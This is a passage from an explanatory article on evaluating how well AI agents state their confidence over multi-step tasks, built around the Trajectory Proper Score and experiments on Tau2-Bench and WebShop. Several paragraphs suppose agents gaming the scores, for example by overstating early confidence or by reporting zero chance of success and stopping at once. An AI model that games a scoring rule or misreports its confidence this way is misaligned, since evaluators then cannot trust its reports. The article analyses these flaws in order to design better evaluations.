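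| | Honest: 0.55, then 0.9 or 0.2 | Overstated start: 0.95, then 0.9 or 0.2 | Overstated end: 0.55, then 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Proper Score | 0.207 | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Last confidence | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Average confidence | 0.156 | 0.196 | 0.136 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.186 | 0.125 | 0.206 |

Only the Trajectory Proper Score ranks the honest agent first without a tie. Scoring only the last confidence ignores the overstated start. Averaging the confidences rewards claiming certainty at the second step, because the exaggeration offsets the earlier doubt. Taking the lowest confidence rewards an overstated start, because the honest 0.55 would lower the combined confidence for runs that turn out to be easy.

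As with single answers, AUROC and risk-coverage curves depend only on how the forecasts rank the runs. Calibration error can be zero for an agent that forecasts a 0.55 probability of success at every step of every task.

### Experiments with one agent

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on one open model, Gemma 4 31B. In 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a test for conversational agents, most of the model's stated confidences were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. When the researchers recalibrated these confidences to match the actual success rate, AUROC changed by only 0.01, while the Trajectory Proper Score, with the log score for S, improved by 5.67.

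The size of that improvement is a poor measure of how often the agent was overconfident. A failed run forecast at 95% confidence has a log loss of 3.0, so an average loss above 5 requires forecasts even closer to certainty, and the loss on those depends on where the evaluator caps the probability. The recalibrated confidences also carried little useful information, since they scored only 0.008 better than a constant forecast of the average success rate.

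Unfinished runs create the same difficulty as skipped forecasts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers excluded 192 of 500 runs because the agent's malformed output had ended them. Another 145 reached the step limit before the outcome was known, which left 163 runs, about a third, with a known result. The runs that reached the limit were three times as long as the completed ones, which suggests their tasks were harder, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

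If the probability of eventual success were known for each unfinished run, one could average the run's scores for success and failure, weighted by that probability. Raghu and colleagues prove that this average is still a proper score for the observed steps, provided that the cutoff carries no information about the outcome. For WebShop, they used a simpler method and counted unfinished runs as failures. The average score rose from −0.816 to −0.657 (higher is better), although the agent had not improved. Its recalibrated confidences were generally low, so counting more runs as failures made them look more accurate. The simpler method also changes the forecast event from eventual success to success within the step limit.

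Another problem is that the theorem requires the evaluator to fix the weights in advance, but in the experiments they were calculated from each run's actual length. Suppose a task has an even chance of succeeding after 9 steps or failing after 29. The first report then has a weight of 0.2 if the agent succeeds and 0.067 if it fails, so the agent gets its best expected score by first reporting a 75% chance of success instead of the true 50%.

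Metaculus has a rule against the same distortion. A question about whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Without a correction, forecasters could improve their score by stating a high probability at first and lowering it near the deadline. Metaculus averages scores over the full planned period and counts the days after an early resolution as zero.

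### When to stop

For an agent, abstaining means stopping or asking for help. Suppose two copies of Model A both report a 0.2 chance of success on a hard task, but only one tries to stop. If the evaluator makes every run continue to the end, both copies get the same Trajectory Proper Score, just as they got the same Brier score when they had to answer every question.

Letting agents stop early creates a different problem. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that their method for unfinished runs doesn't work if someone ends a run because it looks likely to fail, since stopping is then evidence about the outcome. If the evaluator counts stopped runs as failures, an agent can get a perfect score by reporting a 0% chance of success and stopping at once, much as a model can on a single question by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

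An agent can also do better by continuing when its estimate is low. With a penalty of three points for failure, an agent needs a 75% chance of success before finishing the task is worthwhile. Model A begins at 55%, so a rule that compared each estimate with the threshold would stop it immediately, and it would score 0. If it takes one more step and continues only on the easy tasks, it averages 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.30 points, minus the points deducted for that step. To decide well, the agent needs to know both its current chance of success and what another step might reveal.

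An evaluator can test these decisions by saving the state of a simulated task whenever the agent stops, then making the agent continue from that state several times. Raghu and colleagues used repeated continuations to check their treatment of unfinished runs. The success rate of the continuations would show whether stopping was right at a given penalty. A similar check on runs the agent chose to continue would show when it should have stopped earlier. This is often impossible outside a simulation, because the agent may have done something it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.
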